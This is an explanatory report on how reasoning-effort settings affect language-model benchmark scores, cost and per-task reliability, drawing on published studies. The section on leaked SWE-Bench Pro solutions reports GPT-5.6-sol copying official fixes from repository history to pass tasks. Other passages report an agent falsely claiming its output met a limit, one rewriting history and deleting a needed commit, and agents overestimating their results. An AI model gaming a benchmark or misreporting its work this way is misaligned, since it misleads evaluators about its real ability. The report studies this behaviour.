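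A budget has no effect unless the reasoning would otherwise exceed it. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 reasoning tokens per request. The model wrote a median of 420 tokens per turn under the larger budget and 387 under the smaller. The researchers therefore treated the two conditions as repeated samples of the same model rather than as a comparison of effort levels.

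### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed

OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss, so anyone can see that its effort setting is a line in the system prompt. But OpenAI has not explained how it trained gpt-oss or GPT-5.6 to respond to the setting. Raschka suspects that the company combined written examples at each level with rewards that depend on length, and that the effort menu in its products just changes the system prompt. These are educated guesses based on how the models behave and what other companies do.

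Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published their training methods for the effort levels of Claude and Gemini either, or for adaptive thinking, in which Claude varies its reasoning from task to task. Outsiders can measure how many tokens these models use and how well they score at each level, but they cannot tell whether a level was trained with a penalty per token, a token budget, a set of examples or some mixture of these. They also cannot tell whether a disappointing result at a high level comes from the training method or from the task.

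### Longer on average, but not better on every task

None of the published rewards includes a bonus for beating a lower setting. A higher setting only reduces the penalty for long reasoning or allows more of it. If a model solves the algebra problem at low effort but fails it at high effort (a lost task), the failure reduces the high-effort reward no more than any other wrong answer would. Training can therefore raise average accuracy at high effort while the model gets some questions wrong that it used to get right.

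In theory, even a small penalty on each token offers some protection against overthinking. Suppose that accuracy on a question rises with length, peaks and then falls, as in the curves that Wu and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues reported. The best length is then just before the peak, because tokens beyond it would add to the penalty and make the answer worse. A perfectly trained model would therefore stop in time even at max effort. Real models have no access to the curve for each question. They learn habits from many training questions, and a habit of rechecking can still spoil a few answers even if it corrects more than it spoils.

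In DeepSeek's own tests, raising the effort setting increased output length more reliably than it improved scores. On two agentic benchmarks, each run in three harnesses, average output rose with every increase in effort, but in most of the six combinations the score levelled off or dipped at some middle setting. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi K3 on the same tasks with reasoning off and at its three effort levels, and likewise found that more reasoning did not always raise the success rate.

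The recipes also explain why a level's name is a poor guide to how much a model reasons. "High" is the top setting on gpt-oss but the middle one on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Even the same numeric setting could produce different amounts of reasoning on two models, because the amount depends on each developer's choice of k₀ and τ. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment in AI agents, Claude Fable 5.2 at its default setting used about as many tokens as OpenAI's Astra at max and scored about as well.

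Such differences can obscure which of two runs had the higher effort. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested six models at their default settings and again at "high". Five models improved by 2.7 to 5.7 points at "high", while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 59.9 to 56.1. Kimi's "high" run may have had less effort than its default run, because the developer's documentation, *use thinking effort*, gives max as the default. However, Kimi wrote 26% more output tokens per run at "high", which suggests the opposite, although it made far fewer tool calls on the tasks where its score fell.

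## Published score curves across effort levels and kinds of task

A model trained to follow an effort setting usually writes more at higher levels, but testing is needed to find out whether its answers improve. Some developers publish scores for one model at several levels. Outside researchers have made similar comparisons using benchmark databases and their own runs.

### DeepSeek's sweep from effort 25 to 100

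For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek raised the effort number from 25 to 100 and recorded accuracy and output length along the way.

| Test | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% | 8.2 |

At effort 100 the model wrote roughly 2.5 times as many tokens as at 25, but most of the improvement came at the lower efforts. According to DeepSeek, efforts of 60 to 80 give most of the top setting's accuracy for less than half its tokens, while the last step to 100 makes agentic runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and adds little accuracy. The sweep starts well below the public "low" level of 50, so a user who moves from low to max should expect a smaller gain than the table shows.

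Hardly any of the eight benchmarks gained close to the average of 9.2 points. MathArena Apex rose by 40.3 points, from 25.3% to 65.6%, and Apex Shortlist, a related set of contest problems, rose by 11.5. LiveCodeBench rose by 2.6 points and GPQA Diamond by 1.3. Each benchmark counts for an eighth of the average, so MathArena Apex alone accounts for about 5.0 of the 9.2 points. The other seven gained 4.8 points on average.

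DeepSeek also chose the mix of benchmarks. Four of the eight are contest mathematics, and only one, SimpleQA-Verified, consists of short factual questions. If DeepSeek had picked four tests of factual knowledge and one of mathematics, the same model at the same effort settings could have produced a much flatter curve.

Some of the flat curves reflect the tests more than the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 100% on AIME 2026 at effort 100, so AIME cannot measure any benefit from higher effort. The Apex result shows that longer reasoning still helps this model with harder mathematics. The gain on GPQA Diamond is between two and three of its 198 questions. Extra reasoning may add little on science questions, or the model may already solve nearly all the questions where reasoning could help.

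### Effort and harness on software tasks

On software tasks the curves are less regular. DeepSeek's main text describes a steady rise, but its appendix, which covers three harnesses, reports the plateaus and dips mentioned in the previous section. On DeepSWE, the curve was flattest in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where the model also used relatively few extra tokens. In the minimal version of DeepSeek's own harness, the model started with the lowest score, gained the most and used the most extra tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three harnesses gave similar scores throughout.

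Chance could account for many of the dips but probably not for the overall rise. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to the AI company Vellum. If DeepSeek ran each task eight times at every effort level, as it did when comparing harnesses, each score rests on 904 attempts. The standard error of the difference between two scores on this fixed set of tasks is then at most about 2.2 points. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks with three attempts at each, it is at most about 2.9 points. The gains of 8.2 points are much larger than these standard errors, whereas chance would produce dips of a point or two between neighbouring levels.

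The harness can matter as much as the effort level. At maximum effort, the best of eight harness configurations scored 8.7 points higher on DeepSWE than the worst, slightly more than the gain from the whole effort sweep. A team running a coding agent at max effort in a poorly suited harness may therefore gain more by changing the harness than it did by raising the effort.

### Turning reasoning on and turning it up

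*DeepSeek-V4* reports scores for three modes on about twenty benchmarks, so readers can separate the effect of turning reasoning on from the effect of adding more reasoning. The table below shows a selection for V4-Pro, the larger of its two models. The last two columns give each gain as a share of the errors that remained before it, which makes it easier to compare benchmarks with different room for improvement.

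| Benchmark | Non-think | High | Max | Errors removed, Non-think to High | Errors removed, High to Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2026 (contest mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 91% | 20% |
| LiveCodeBench | 56.8% | 89.8% | 93.5% | 76% | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 60% | 9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% | 29% | 5% |
| MathArena Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% | 27% | 15% |
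| MMLU-Pro | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 25% | 3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 10% | 13% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.1% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 5% | 2% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% | 2% | 22% |

Turning reasoning on removed most of the errors in mathematics and competitive programming but almost none on short factual questions. This fits the theoretical prediction that written steps help with work that must be done in sequence but cannot supply missing facts. The gains on the two agentic benchmarks were small, plausibly because an agent with reasoning off still works step by step, writing a command, reading the result and carrying both into the next call.

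At Max, V4-Pro gained 11.7 points on SimpleQA-Verified, surprisingly more than on Apex. The longer trace may have helped the model recall facts stored in its weights, as the theory allows. V4-Flash, the smaller model, improved more evenly on the same test, from 23.1% to 28.9% and then 34.1%. Higher effort can therefore help with factual questions, but it did not make up for the smaller model's weaker knowledge, since V4-Flash at Max scored below V4-Pro with reasoning off. On LiveCodeBench and Apex, by contrast, V4-Flash at Max beat V4-Pro at High.

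Max scored higher than High in 40 of the 42 pairs of scores that DeepSeek reports across both models, although many of the individual gains are too small to mean much on their own. The exceptions were V4-Flash on MMLU-Pro, which fell by 0.2 points, and V4-Pro on MCPAtlas, a test of tool use, which fell by 0.6.

The modes differed in more than reasoning effort. Besides the larger context window, V4-Pro at Max had a different mathematics prompt that asked for a rigorous proof of the answer. That prompt cannot explain the whole improvement on Apex, because V4-Flash improved from 19.1% to 33.0% without it.

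### Best scores in place of curves

Full curves are harder to find for the leading closed models. The results tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, give one score per benchmark, with a note that scores are "the maximum at any effort". Such tables don't show whether a model scored worse at a higher effort level than at a lower one.

Taking the maximum also inflates scores slightly. If a model is equally good at five effort levels and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the five will exceed the model's true score by about 2.3 points on average. The best score may also come from a different level than the one people use. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists medium as the default for GPT-6 Astra.

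In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored highest among leading models on FrontierCode, a test of production-quality programming, "even at medium effort". This is only one point on the score curve, so it does not show how much a higher effort level would add.

Even a full curve is less useful for models this strong, because their scores on some benchmarks are already close to 100%. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which leaves about eight questions wrong, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Evaluators have responded with harder tests. Artificial Analysis now ranks models with an index of nine benchmarks that excludes AIME, GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek's two comparisons of effort levels each include three of those four.

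### The Token Economy Score

Three researchers at Lenovo used these older tests to ask which kinds of task repay the extra tokens. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, analysed 151 runs, each pairing one model configuration with one of seven benchmarks. They took most scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and ran several open-weight models themselves. Their measure, the Token Economy Score (TES), divides the gain in accuracy by the growth in output:

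TES = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without reasoning) / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without reasoning)

Accuracy is in percentage points, and the token counts include the trace and the visible answer. A gain of 5 points for five times as many tokens gives a TES of 1, which Wani and colleagues treat as the break-even point. They acknowledge that this threshold is a convention, since a percentage point matters more in some applications than in others.

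The same formula can compare two effort levels. In DeepSeek's sweep, output on MathArena Apex grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens per response, or 2.96 times, while accuracy rose by 40.3 points. The TES of that change is 40.3 / 2.96, or about 13.6. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by 1.3 points. DeepSeek says output grew 2.0 to 3.1 times on every benchmark, so the TES for GPQA Diamond is between 0.4 and 0.7.

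Wani and colleagues compared most models with a version from the same family that had reasoning off. The Gemini models had no such version, so the researchers compared them with the best non-reasoning model on each benchmark, which mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between the models. The average results varied by type of task:

| Benchmark | Type of task, as the researchers classify it | Average TES |
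|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Step-by-step inference | Highest of the seven |
| LiveCodeBench | Step-by-step inference | Above 1 |
| IFBench | Following several instructions at once | Above 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist questions at the frontier | Slightly positive |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | Hard to interpret, because scores without reasoning are near zero |
| GPQA Diamond | Knowledge recall | Low |
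| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge recall | Low |

The researchers conclude that the structure of a task predicts the benefit of reasoning better than its difficulty does. The contrast between AIME and MMLU-Pro supports this, as do DeepSeek's figures. GPQA Diamond fits less well under "knowledge recall", because reasoning removed 60% of V4-Pro's errors there and many of its questions require calculation as well as facts. V4-Pro's TES on GPQA at High was still only 0.68. If the gain was close to the 16 points that DeepSeek measured, the model must have used more than 20 times as many tokens with reasoning on, and the low score would reflect that token use rather than a lack of improvement.

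The TES formula has some odd properties. A model that gains half a point with no extra tokens gets a TES of 0.5, which counts as below break-even. When accuracy falls, using more tokens raises the score. A 2-point loss gives −1 at twice the tokens but −0.2 at ten times.

TES will also usually fall as effort rises, even if a model improves as steadily as the o1 chart suggested. If every doubling of tokens adds 10 points, TES is 5 at twice the baseline, 5 at four times, 3.75 at eight times and 2.5 at sixteen times. Wani and colleagues found a lower TES at higher settings in every model family they compared at several levels, but this is weak evidence that reasoning has stopped helping. The change in accuracy is more informative.

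### Whether the reported falls are real

Wani and colleagues list seven increases in effort level. Accuracy rose with five of them and fell with two. They describe the falls as consistent with overthinking, in which extra tokens introduce spurious alternatives or needless doubts.

The last column of this table gives a rough standard error for each difference, treating the two scores as separate samples with one attempt per question. It assumes accuracy of 95% on AIME, 90% on GPQA and LiveCodeBench, 87% on MMLU-Pro and 40% on Humanity's Last Exam. Wani and colleagues give no fixed number of problems for LiveCodeBench, so the table assumes a generous 1,000.

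| Model | Benchmark | Change of level | Change in accuracy | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | High to xhigh | +0.3 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | High to xhigh | +1.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | High to Max | −1.7 | 3.0 |
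| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to Max | +2.4 | 1.4 |

Neither fall is clearly distinguishable from noise. The 1.7 points on GPQA Diamond are about three questions. Even if Max had lost three questions in a single run and gained none, the result could easily be chance, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The same questions appear at both levels, so the true standard errors are probably smaller than those in the table, and repeated attempts would reduce them further. But on LiveCodeBench, even if only 5% of 1,000 problems had changed outcome, the standard error would be 0.7 points, still more than the fall.

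DeepSeek's own measurements instead show V4-Pro gaining 1.0 point on GPQA Diamond between the same two modes. Both sources show a gain on Humanity's Last Exam, of 2.4 points in one and 3.2 in the other. Max probably makes little difference to V4-Pro's score on GPQA Diamond and helps somewhat on Humanity's Last Exam.

GPT-5.2's gain of 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, which the researchers classify as a recall benchmark, is the only change in the table that clearly exceeds its standard error. The TES of 0.26 implies that this gain took almost six times as many tokens. MMLU-Pro has far more questions than the other tests, so researchers can measure even a small benefit there.

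### Agentic benchmarks

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agentic benchmarks covering programming, web navigation, science and customer service, with 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. The abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs".

The detailed result is weaker. The researchers compared two effort settings across 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, using four models. The higher setting improved accuracy in 15 combinations and produced equal or lower accuracy in the other 21. If effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 15 or fewer improvements would occur about one time in five. The result is evidence against a large, general benefit from higher effort, but it doesn't establish that higher effort did harm.

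The design also limits how far the result applies to effort levels today. The researchers ran three of the four models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, without reasoning and at "high". High meant a budget of only 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software connecting the models to the harness. They compared low and high effort only on OpenAI's o4-mini. For most evaluations, they could afford only one run per task. On three of the benchmarks, agents also ran into faults such as crashing browsers and missing files in roughly 40% of failed tasks, and more reasoning may do little about those.

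All four models are now more than a year old, and Princeton's SAgE team has stopped adding new ones to its leaderboard site, *HAL*. According to *HAL*, the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher on one of the nine benchmarks in a Claude Code harness than in the original one. After this result and some corrections to grading errors, the team declared the benchmark solved. The original harness had evidently kept the model's score well below what it could achieve, and it could also have obscured the benefit of extra reasoning.

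In most newer tests on agentic tasks, higher effort raises scores, though by very different amounts. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gave agents sequences of five tasks that required tools. Raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's effort increased the share of sequences it completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a version where conditions drifted. Each figure is based on only 20 sequences, but chance alone would almost never produce a rise from 2 successes to 18.

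*SWE-Test* (2026), which measures how well models find software vulnerabilities, produced a less certain result with GLM-5.1. With feedback on its attempts, the model succeeded in 25.0% of trials at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, the rates were 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3%. There were 60 trials at each level, so the apparent dip at medium effort without feedback is a difference between four successes and two. The rise from 25.0% to 38.3% with feedback is only about 1.6 standard errors.

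*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 runs in which coding agents searched for statistical models. The effect of effort on quality depended on the metric, and effort most clearly affected the resources the agents used. Many agents also overestimated the quality of their own results, and this showed no sign of improving at higher effort.

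Even when more effort reliably raises the average score, it can worsen results that matter to a particular user. Sun and colleagues found that on some agentic benchmarks, models failed tasks they had solved at lower effort, even though the total score rose. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, five of six models improved at high effort, but the models also gave in more often during conflicts. They gave in only at high effort in 66 matched pairs of runs, compared with 37 pairs in which they gave in only at the default setting.

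The sixth model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much worse at high effort on tasks that required initiative, such as noticing a problem in the shared workspace that nobody had been assigned to fix. On 28 such tasks, it passed 52% of runs at the default setting and 27% at high, although it could do the basic work alone at either setting. At high effort it concentrated on its assigned work and read less of the workspace.

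## Experiments that run the same tasks at different effort levels

A published score curve does not show lost tasks, meaning tasks that a model solves at lower effort but fails at higher effort. Finding them requires each task's result at each effort level. Sun and colleagues collected these results for eight models on four benchmarks.

### Eight models on four benchmarks

For each model and benchmark, they kept the tasks, the prompts and the harness fixed and changed only the effort setting. The benchmarks were AIME 2026, GPQA Diamond, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Bench Pro. To limit costs, they used only 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four from each of its 11 repositories, and skipped the max level on the four proprietary models.

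The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed from its lowest effort level with reasoning on to the highest level tested. SWE-Bench Pro appears twice because the original contains leaked solutions, which the researchers removed in a corrected version.

| Model | Levels | AIME | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench Pro, original | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | Low to xhigh | +21.0 | +21.3 | +45.5 | +9.1 |
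| GPT-5.6-terra | Low to xhigh | +7.3 | +9.0 | +15.9 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Low to xhigh | +3.0 | +5.6 | +15.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Low to xhigh | +25.0 | +18.0 | +25.0 | −6.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | High to max | +4.3 | 0.0 | +4.5 | −11.4 |
| Inkling | Low to max | +16.7 | +5.6 | +47.7 | +29.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Low to max | +25.0 | −4.5 | +27.3 | +15.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Low to max | −1.0 | +13.5 | +25.0 | +18.2 |
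| Average | | +12.7 | +8.6 | +25.9 | +8.2 |

Higher effort raised the average score on all of these tests. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.6-sol gained 2.1 points and Inkling gained 22.6. Some models' scores fell, but mostly by small amounts. GLM-5.2 lost 11.4 points on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, which is only five tasks.

Some failures at high effort may come from cost and time limits, which longer runs are more likely to exceed. The SWE-Bench Pro scoring rule counted any run that cost more than $5 as a failure, even if its code passed the tests, and Terminal-Bench sets a time limit for each task.

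### Gained and lost tasks

GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at high effort but 73 at xhigh, because it solved five tasks it had failed at high and failed eight it had solved. Each of the eight models, including those whose totals rose, failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest.

Even with several attempts per question, models sometimes failed questions at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort. A GPQA question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. Inkling solved 16 more questions at medium effort than at low, but at medium it failed all four attempts on five questions it had solved at low.

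Sun and colleagues conclude that a user can't rely on a higher effort setting to solve every task that a lower one solved. They do not claim that effort caused the new failures, because they ran the agentic tasks only once at each level and the failures could also be due to chance.

### How many losses chance can produce

Suppose a model solves the algebra problem from the first section 80% of the time at both low and high effort. With one run at each level, the problem counts as lost when the low-effort run succeeds and the high-effort run fails, which happens 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. It counts as gained when the reverse happens, which is equally likely. In general, if the chance of success is p at the lower level and q at the higher one, the chance of a loss is p(1 − q) and the chance of a gain is (1 − p)q.

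The next table applies this to 20 tasks with the same chances of success.

| Success at lower effort | Success at higher effort | Expected losses | Expected gains | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| 80% | 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 97% |
| 70% | 80% | 2.8 | 4.8 | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 1.0 | 9.0 | 64% |

In the last two rows, higher effort improves the model's chances on every task, but the model will probably still lose at least one. It is therefore unsurprising that all eight models lost tasks on Terminal-Bench.

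The result for GPT-5.6-sol is also consistent with chance. If the model had an 80% chance of solving each of 41 of the 89 tasks at both effort levels, and the other tasks always came out the same way, it would gain about 6.6 tasks and lose about 6.6 on average. That makes about 13 changes, the same number as in the experiment. If each of 13 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as the observed eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

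Guessing can explain Inkling's five lost GPQA questions. A model that guesses among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts and a 32% chance of being wrong on all four. If it guesses on a question at both effort levels, that question has a 22% chance (68% × 32%) of counting as lost, so about 23 such questions would produce five losses on average.

To measure the role of chance directly, Sun and colleagues analysed runs that the developers of DeepSWE had released, with four runs per task at each level. Their results allow a comparison between a change of effort and a simple rerun. For any two runs of the same tasks,

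share lost by the second run = share solved by at least one run − share solved by the second run.

A first run, at either low or xhigh effort, can be compared with a second run at xhigh. The share of tasks lost, meaning those the first run solves and the second doesn't, equals the share solved by at least one run minus the share solved by the second. The second run's share is the same in both comparisons, so the difference in lost tasks equals the difference between the shares solved by at least one run.

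| Model | Solved by a low run or an xhigh run | Solved by either of two xhigh runs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 57.1% | 70.6% | −13.5 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 64.6% | 72.0% | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.8% | 79.9% | −3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.0% | 64.2% | −5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (high and max) | 57.5% | 61.5% | −4.0 |

For all five models, the xhigh run (max for GLM-5.2) failed fewer tasks that a lower-effort run had solved than tasks that another run at its own level had solved. This is partly because the lower-effort run solved fewer tasks overall, so the comparison doesn't rule out that higher effort hurts on particular tasks. But the number of these failures alone isn't evidence of harm, because rerunning at the same level produces even more of them.

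Some losses remained when the researchers counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Between high and xhigh, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12, and its total fell from 90 to 85 of 113. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. Chance can still produce losses under this stricter rule, because a task with a 16% chance of success on each run at either level has a 25% chance of counting as lost. Sun and colleagues say the reversals in the repeated runs occurred at rates comparable to chance.

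They also argue that the cause of a loss makes little difference to a user who gets only one run. The user is equally disappointed either way, but the cause does matter when choosing an effort level. If a rerun at the same level would lose as many tasks, the risk of a loss is no reason to choose lower effort, and the average score and the cost are better guides.

### Larger falls when reasoning is first turned on

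Some scores fell between reasoning off and low effort by more than chance is likely to explain. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Inkling solved 28 of 44 tasks with reasoning off and 8 at low. Even if the 8 were all different tasks, so that 28 were lost and 8 gained, chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in a thousand comparisons. Inkling's score on the corrected version also fell, from 43.2% to 25.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 75.3% of Terminal-Bench with reasoning off and 57.3% at low, and did not return to 75.3% until xhigh.

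An agent with reasoning off can still reason by taking actions. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low. A low setting may therefore add a little hidden reasoning but make the model stop much sooner. The researchers did not test this explanation, and low effort does not always score worse than no reasoning. GPT-5.6-sol scored 66.3% on Terminal-Bench with reasoning off and 76.4% at low.

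### Two requests for the same effort level

*The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) almost directly tests how much results vary without a change in effort. Moon fixed the analysis plan before examining any results, then had Claude Sonnet 5 answer each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems five times with effort set to high and five times with no effort setting in the request. The model answered correctly in 139 of 150 attempts with the high setting and 137 of 150 without a setting, a difference of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +4.7).

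Moon points out that Anthropic's documented default for this model is high effort with adaptive thinking, so both requests should have run at the same effort level. The result therefore can't show whether high effort beats medium or low.

The average cost per call still differed, at $0.080 with high effort stated and $0.070 without, and the interval for the difference, $0.002 to $0.020, excludes zero. The median costs were almost the same, at $0.042 and $0.041, so most of the gap comes from a minority of expensive answers. Moon also put the call with high effort first in every pair instead of randomising the order. The difference may be due to chance or an undocumented feature of the service, so a small cost difference between two real effort levels is weak evidence that effort caused it.

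Sun and colleagues measured 96.7% for the same model on the same problems at high effort, while Moon measured 92.7%. Sun and colleagues used a different prompt and allowed 128,000 output tokens per answer, twice Moon's limit. The 4-point gap is larger than the gain many models show between neighbouring effort levels, so a comparison of levels should not combine scores from separate experiments.

### More checking at higher effort

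Higher effort also changed how the agents worked. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in the agents' records on 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 tasks from the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, using a published scheme that sorts actions into groups such as learning and evaluation. Of all the groups, evaluation's share of steps changed the most between the lowest and highest effort levels.

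On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more often at the highest effort level, whether they passed a task at both levels or failed it at both. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it passed at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both.

The extra checks did not change the outcome of these tasks. However, the comparison excludes the tasks whose outcome changed, the only ones where checking could have turned a failure into a pass. It shows that agents often check more without benefit, but not that checking is useless overall.

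In two of the lost tasks, the agent's own checks missed what the benchmark's tests required. The Terminal-Bench task dna-insert sets a numerical limit. At its highest effort, GPT-5.6-sol reported that its output met the limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test, while the low-effort run passed. The other task was to remove sensitive material from a code repository. GLM-5.2 ran more checks at max effort than at its lower level, but it also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a commit (a saved change) that the test required. The lower-effort run kept the commit and passed.

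### Leaked solutions on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from changes that developers made to real software. In the original version, the agent's copy of a repository can contain later history, including the commit that solves the task, so an agent that searches the history can copy the official solution.

GPT-5.6-sol read that commit on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. On one task from the Open Library repository, the model with reasoning off took 15 calls to work out a fix from the problem description and the code. At xhigh it did the same work, then found the official fix, replaced its own file with it, ran the tests that came with the fix and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. This took 27 calls. Both runs passed.

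For the corrected version, the researchers removed the history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages. GPT-5.6-sol's score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. It failed eight tasks that it had solved in the original version and solved no new ones. At low effort, its score fell only from 61.4% to 59.1%, so the original 15.9-point gain from low to xhigh disappeared.

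The other seven models also scored lower on the corrected version at their highest effort level, by 11.4 to 29.5 points. Across all eight models, the average gain from higher effort shrank from 25.9 points to 8.2. Leaked solutions probably explain much of that difference, since higher effort made GPT-5.6-sol far more likely to look for them. But the new restrictions also blocked ordinary online documentation, which may also have contributed.

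Looking up an existing fix can be sensible in real work, but a gain from copying will not carry over to new bugs, which usually have no finished solution to find. Even in the corrected version, GPT-5.6-sol tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh. The restrictions blocked these attempts, so at high effort some of its work went into a strategy that could no longer succeed.

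### Stock ranking and trading strategies

*The Price of Thought* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested whether more reasoning helps a model predict share prices. Much of what will move a price has not happened yet, whereas in mathematics and programming a model often has all the information it needs and has to work out the consequences.

Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with reasoning turned off in three models: DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini has no guaranteed way to turn reasoning off, so they used its "minimal" setting instead. On 241 trading days in 2024, the models ranked the same 100 US stocks by expected return over the next five trading days. They received numerical data, news articles, or news articles with company names and other identifying details removed. Chen and Wang used a fixed rule to turn the rankings into trades, buying the ten highest-ranked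 stocks and betting against the ten lowest, and subtracted trading costs.

Low effort did better in six of the nine comparisons and worse in three, but all nine intervals included zero, so none showed a reliable gain. The largest estimate was DeepSeek's gain of 6.2 basis points (0.062 percentage points) a day with numerical data, or about 15 percentage points over 250 trading days before compounding. The interval for that 250-day figure runs from a loss of about 18 points to a gain of about 49.

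The experiment was far too noisy to detect a benefit of 0.25 basis points a day, the smallest its designers considered worthwhile. Even the narrowest of the nine intervals extends about 4.3 basis points on either side of its estimate. Narrowing that to 0.25 would require roughly 300 times as much data, or about 300 years of trading days. Chen and Wang describe the nine results as inconclusive and do not claim that reasoning has no effect.

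The GPT comparison also involved very little reasoning. The model used about 371,000 reasoning tokens over the whole study. Half of its 8,088 tasks ran at low effort, which works out to about 92 tokens for each of those tasks, or fewer than four per stock. The results therefore show little about the effect of using thousands of reasoning tokens per task.

Chen and Wang also ran each model three times on a subset of 48 dates. With names removed from the news, low effort reduced DeepSeek's returns in all three runs, by an average of 9.0 basis points a day (interval 1.8 to 16.2), which they classify as harm. Over the full year, however, the same comparison gave an estimated gain of 1.4 points, and repeated runs on the same dates can't show how the model would do in other market conditions. The result was also one of nine comparisons on the subset. If the nine were independent and none had a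 real effect, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 37% of the time.

For GPT with the same kind of news, the estimated effect of low effort was +5.8 in one run, −6.7 in the next and −2.4 in the third. A single backtest could therefore have supported either setting. DeepSeek was the only model Chen and Wang tested at several higher levels. With ordinary news, its maximum effort beat high effort by 4.6 basis points a day but did not beat turning reasoning off, so a gain from one level to the next doesn't mean that reasoning improves results overall.

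*Quant-Arena* (2026) tested agents that design whole trading strategies and also found no steady improvement with more effort. Claude Opus scored 44.3 out of 100 at medium effort and 41.4 at max, and Kimi scored 38.3 at low and 31.9 at max. The highest level was best for only three of nine models. With about four levels per model, chance alone would make the highest level best for about two of the nine, so the result is close to what we would expect if effort made no difference, and it is not evidence that maximum effort is harmful.

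### Web research

FutureSearch, a company that builds web-research agents, tests them on Deep Research Bench. Its *How Much Does Deep Research Cost?* reports that Claude 4.6 Opus scored 53.1% at low effort and 55.0% at high effort, which cost more than twice as much. FutureSearch's *LLM Cost vs. Accuracy* lists Gemini 3 Flash at 50.4% with minimal effort and 49.9% with low effort.

These comparisons require results on at least 150 tasks. At that number, the difference for Claude would equal about three more complete successes, and the difference for Gemini less than one. Neither is large enough to establish a real change in quality, though Claude's result suggests that low effort reduces quality only slightly on this kind of work.

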